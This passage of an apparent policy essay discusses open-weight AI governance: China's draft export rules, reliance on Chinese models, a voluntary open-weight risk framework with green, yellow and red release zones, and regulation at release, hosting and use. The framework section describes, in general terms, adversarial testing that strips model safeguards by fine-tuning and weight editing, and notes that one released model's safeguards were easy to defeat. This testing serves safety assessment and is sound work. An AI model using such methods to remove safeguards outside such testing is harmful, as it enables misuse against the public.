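The draft is less strict about a public release than about a private installation for one foreign customer, although the public release reaches far more people. That makes little sense if the only aim is to prevent misuse, but it fits China's interest in having the world adopt its models. Even with an automatic licence, the government would know about a release in advance and have a procedure it could later tighten.

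Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, giving the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. These requirements suit a sale to a known customer better than a public upload. Public consultation ended on 15 November, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that registration applies until final rules replace it.

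The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes talks in July 2026 between China's commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the companies' best models. The options went as far as barring public release. Moonshot AI still published the weights of Kimi K3 later that month. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, but the open releases have continued.

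In China, the main rules for generative AI services date from 2023 and apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say these rules focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights more than on dangerous abilities. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, recommends but does not require that developers and open-source communities tell users about a model's risks and state which uses they prohibit.

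### Depending on another country's open models

Chinese export rules matter abroad because so many people build on Chinese models. In June 2026, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* called Chinese models "unavoidable" in the global market. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) treats Beijing's draft as a possible shift away from its long support for open weights. It also considers the implications for AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it relies on.

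Zingg and colleagues divide sovereignty into control over existing systems and the ability to develop new ones or obtain them without depending on a single supplier. A downloaded model provides much of that control. If China stopped all open releases, Rio could still run and fine-tune its model.

Downloaded weights do much less to help a country make the next model. If the length of cyber tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 5.7 months, a model left unchanged for a year will manage tasks only about a quarter as long as the newest model can. A government that used the old model to defend its networks would fall behind attackers with newer ones.

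Users can also come to depend on the services around a free model. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the Chinese strategy to Huawei's expansion in telecommunications: companies give away the weights, sell products around them and benefit from the dependence this creates. Customers can reduce this dependence by saving copies of the weights, making sure their applications work with more than one model and using another supplier's servers.

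A fully open model such as Apertus offers more independence, because another country could study its data and training methods and continue the work. But the Swiss team trained it on NVIDIA hardware, so a country that copied the whole project would still need foreign chips. Most countries can reduce their dependence on any one supplier much more easily than they can end it.

### The November 2026 risk framework

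The Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework is the most detailed attempt so far to tell developers when to publish a very capable model. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai. It is voluntary and applies only to open models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models. It covers misuse and accidents, but leaves out loss of control over AI because the two organisations found no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse.

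The framework recommends judging four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people might use the model, and what controls would apply there
- **Threat source:** who might misuse it, from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to teams with as much money and skill as the developer
- **Enabling capability:** what the model could do after a skilled attacker had fine-tuned it, not just what it does as released
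- **Societal resilience:** how well society could prevent the harm or recover from it

A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. Open models should cross it at a lower level of ability than closed ones, because developers of open models can't rely on account checks or filters.

Before release, the developer should attack its own model by fine-tuning it for harmful tasks, editing its weights and trying other ways to remove its safeguards. Outside auditors should have full access to the weights. The developer should also compare the altered model with existing tools and other models to estimate how much risk releasing the weights would add. A model more capable than any closed one should get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while a model well behind the best needs only simpler checks.

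The results place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Level of risk | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even if people remove the safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation, and collect reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable with extra protection | Release in stages, or give access only to approved users or through an API |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

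Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Security partners tested the model first. Z.ai then offered wider access through an API and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging gave defenders some time to prepare, but the published model's safeguards were still easy to defeat.

The framework has no numerical formula for combining its four factors, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. A developer under commercial pressure could also choose the more convenient zone, and outsiders could not easily prove that choice wrong. Publishing test results and a written explanation of the decision would at least let others dispute it.

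Under the framework, acceptability also depends on societal resilience, so a model may be acceptable in a society with strong defences but not in one with weak defences. Published weights are available in both at once, so a developer that takes the test seriously would have to consider the least protected places where people could use the model to cause serious harm.

### Rules at release, at hosting and at use

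Only rules that apply at release can take effect before copies exist. Özcan and colleagues favour such rules and would allow more openness for models whose developers have shown them to be safe. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk follow similar reasoning. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules that penalise open models would favour companies with closed models and let other countries lead in open models. The companies behind the July letter share that view, though many profit from selling chips, hosting or services for open models.

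R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a dangerous ability or only determines who can use it easily, which is the right question to ask about each release.

Anthropic argues in its statement on open-weight models that the most dangerous model might be one that an authoritarian government trains in secret and gives only to its military. No rule on publication would prevent this danger.

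Governments can regulate model hosting without predicting every harm before release. They could require companies that run powerful models to verify large customers, keep records and report serious attacks. The framework supports moving such checks to hosts, but strict rules would reduce privacy for small hosts and their customers, and wouldn't cover people who run models themselves. Strict rules seem most justified for models too large for ordinary computers and for sites that distribute models made for abuse.

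Laws on use punish the person who commits fraud or makes abusive images, whichever model they used. The July letter takes this approach to distillation, calling for targeted rules against unlawful copying instead of limits on a technique that many developers use. Such laws leave researchers and artists free to work with open models, but they depend on catching the offender. That is adequate for many ordinary harms, but not for a biological attack, where punishment would come after people had died. The case for controlling release is therefore strongest for a model that would give many people a new ability to cause irreversible harm, and it weakens once they can download an equally capable model elsewhere.
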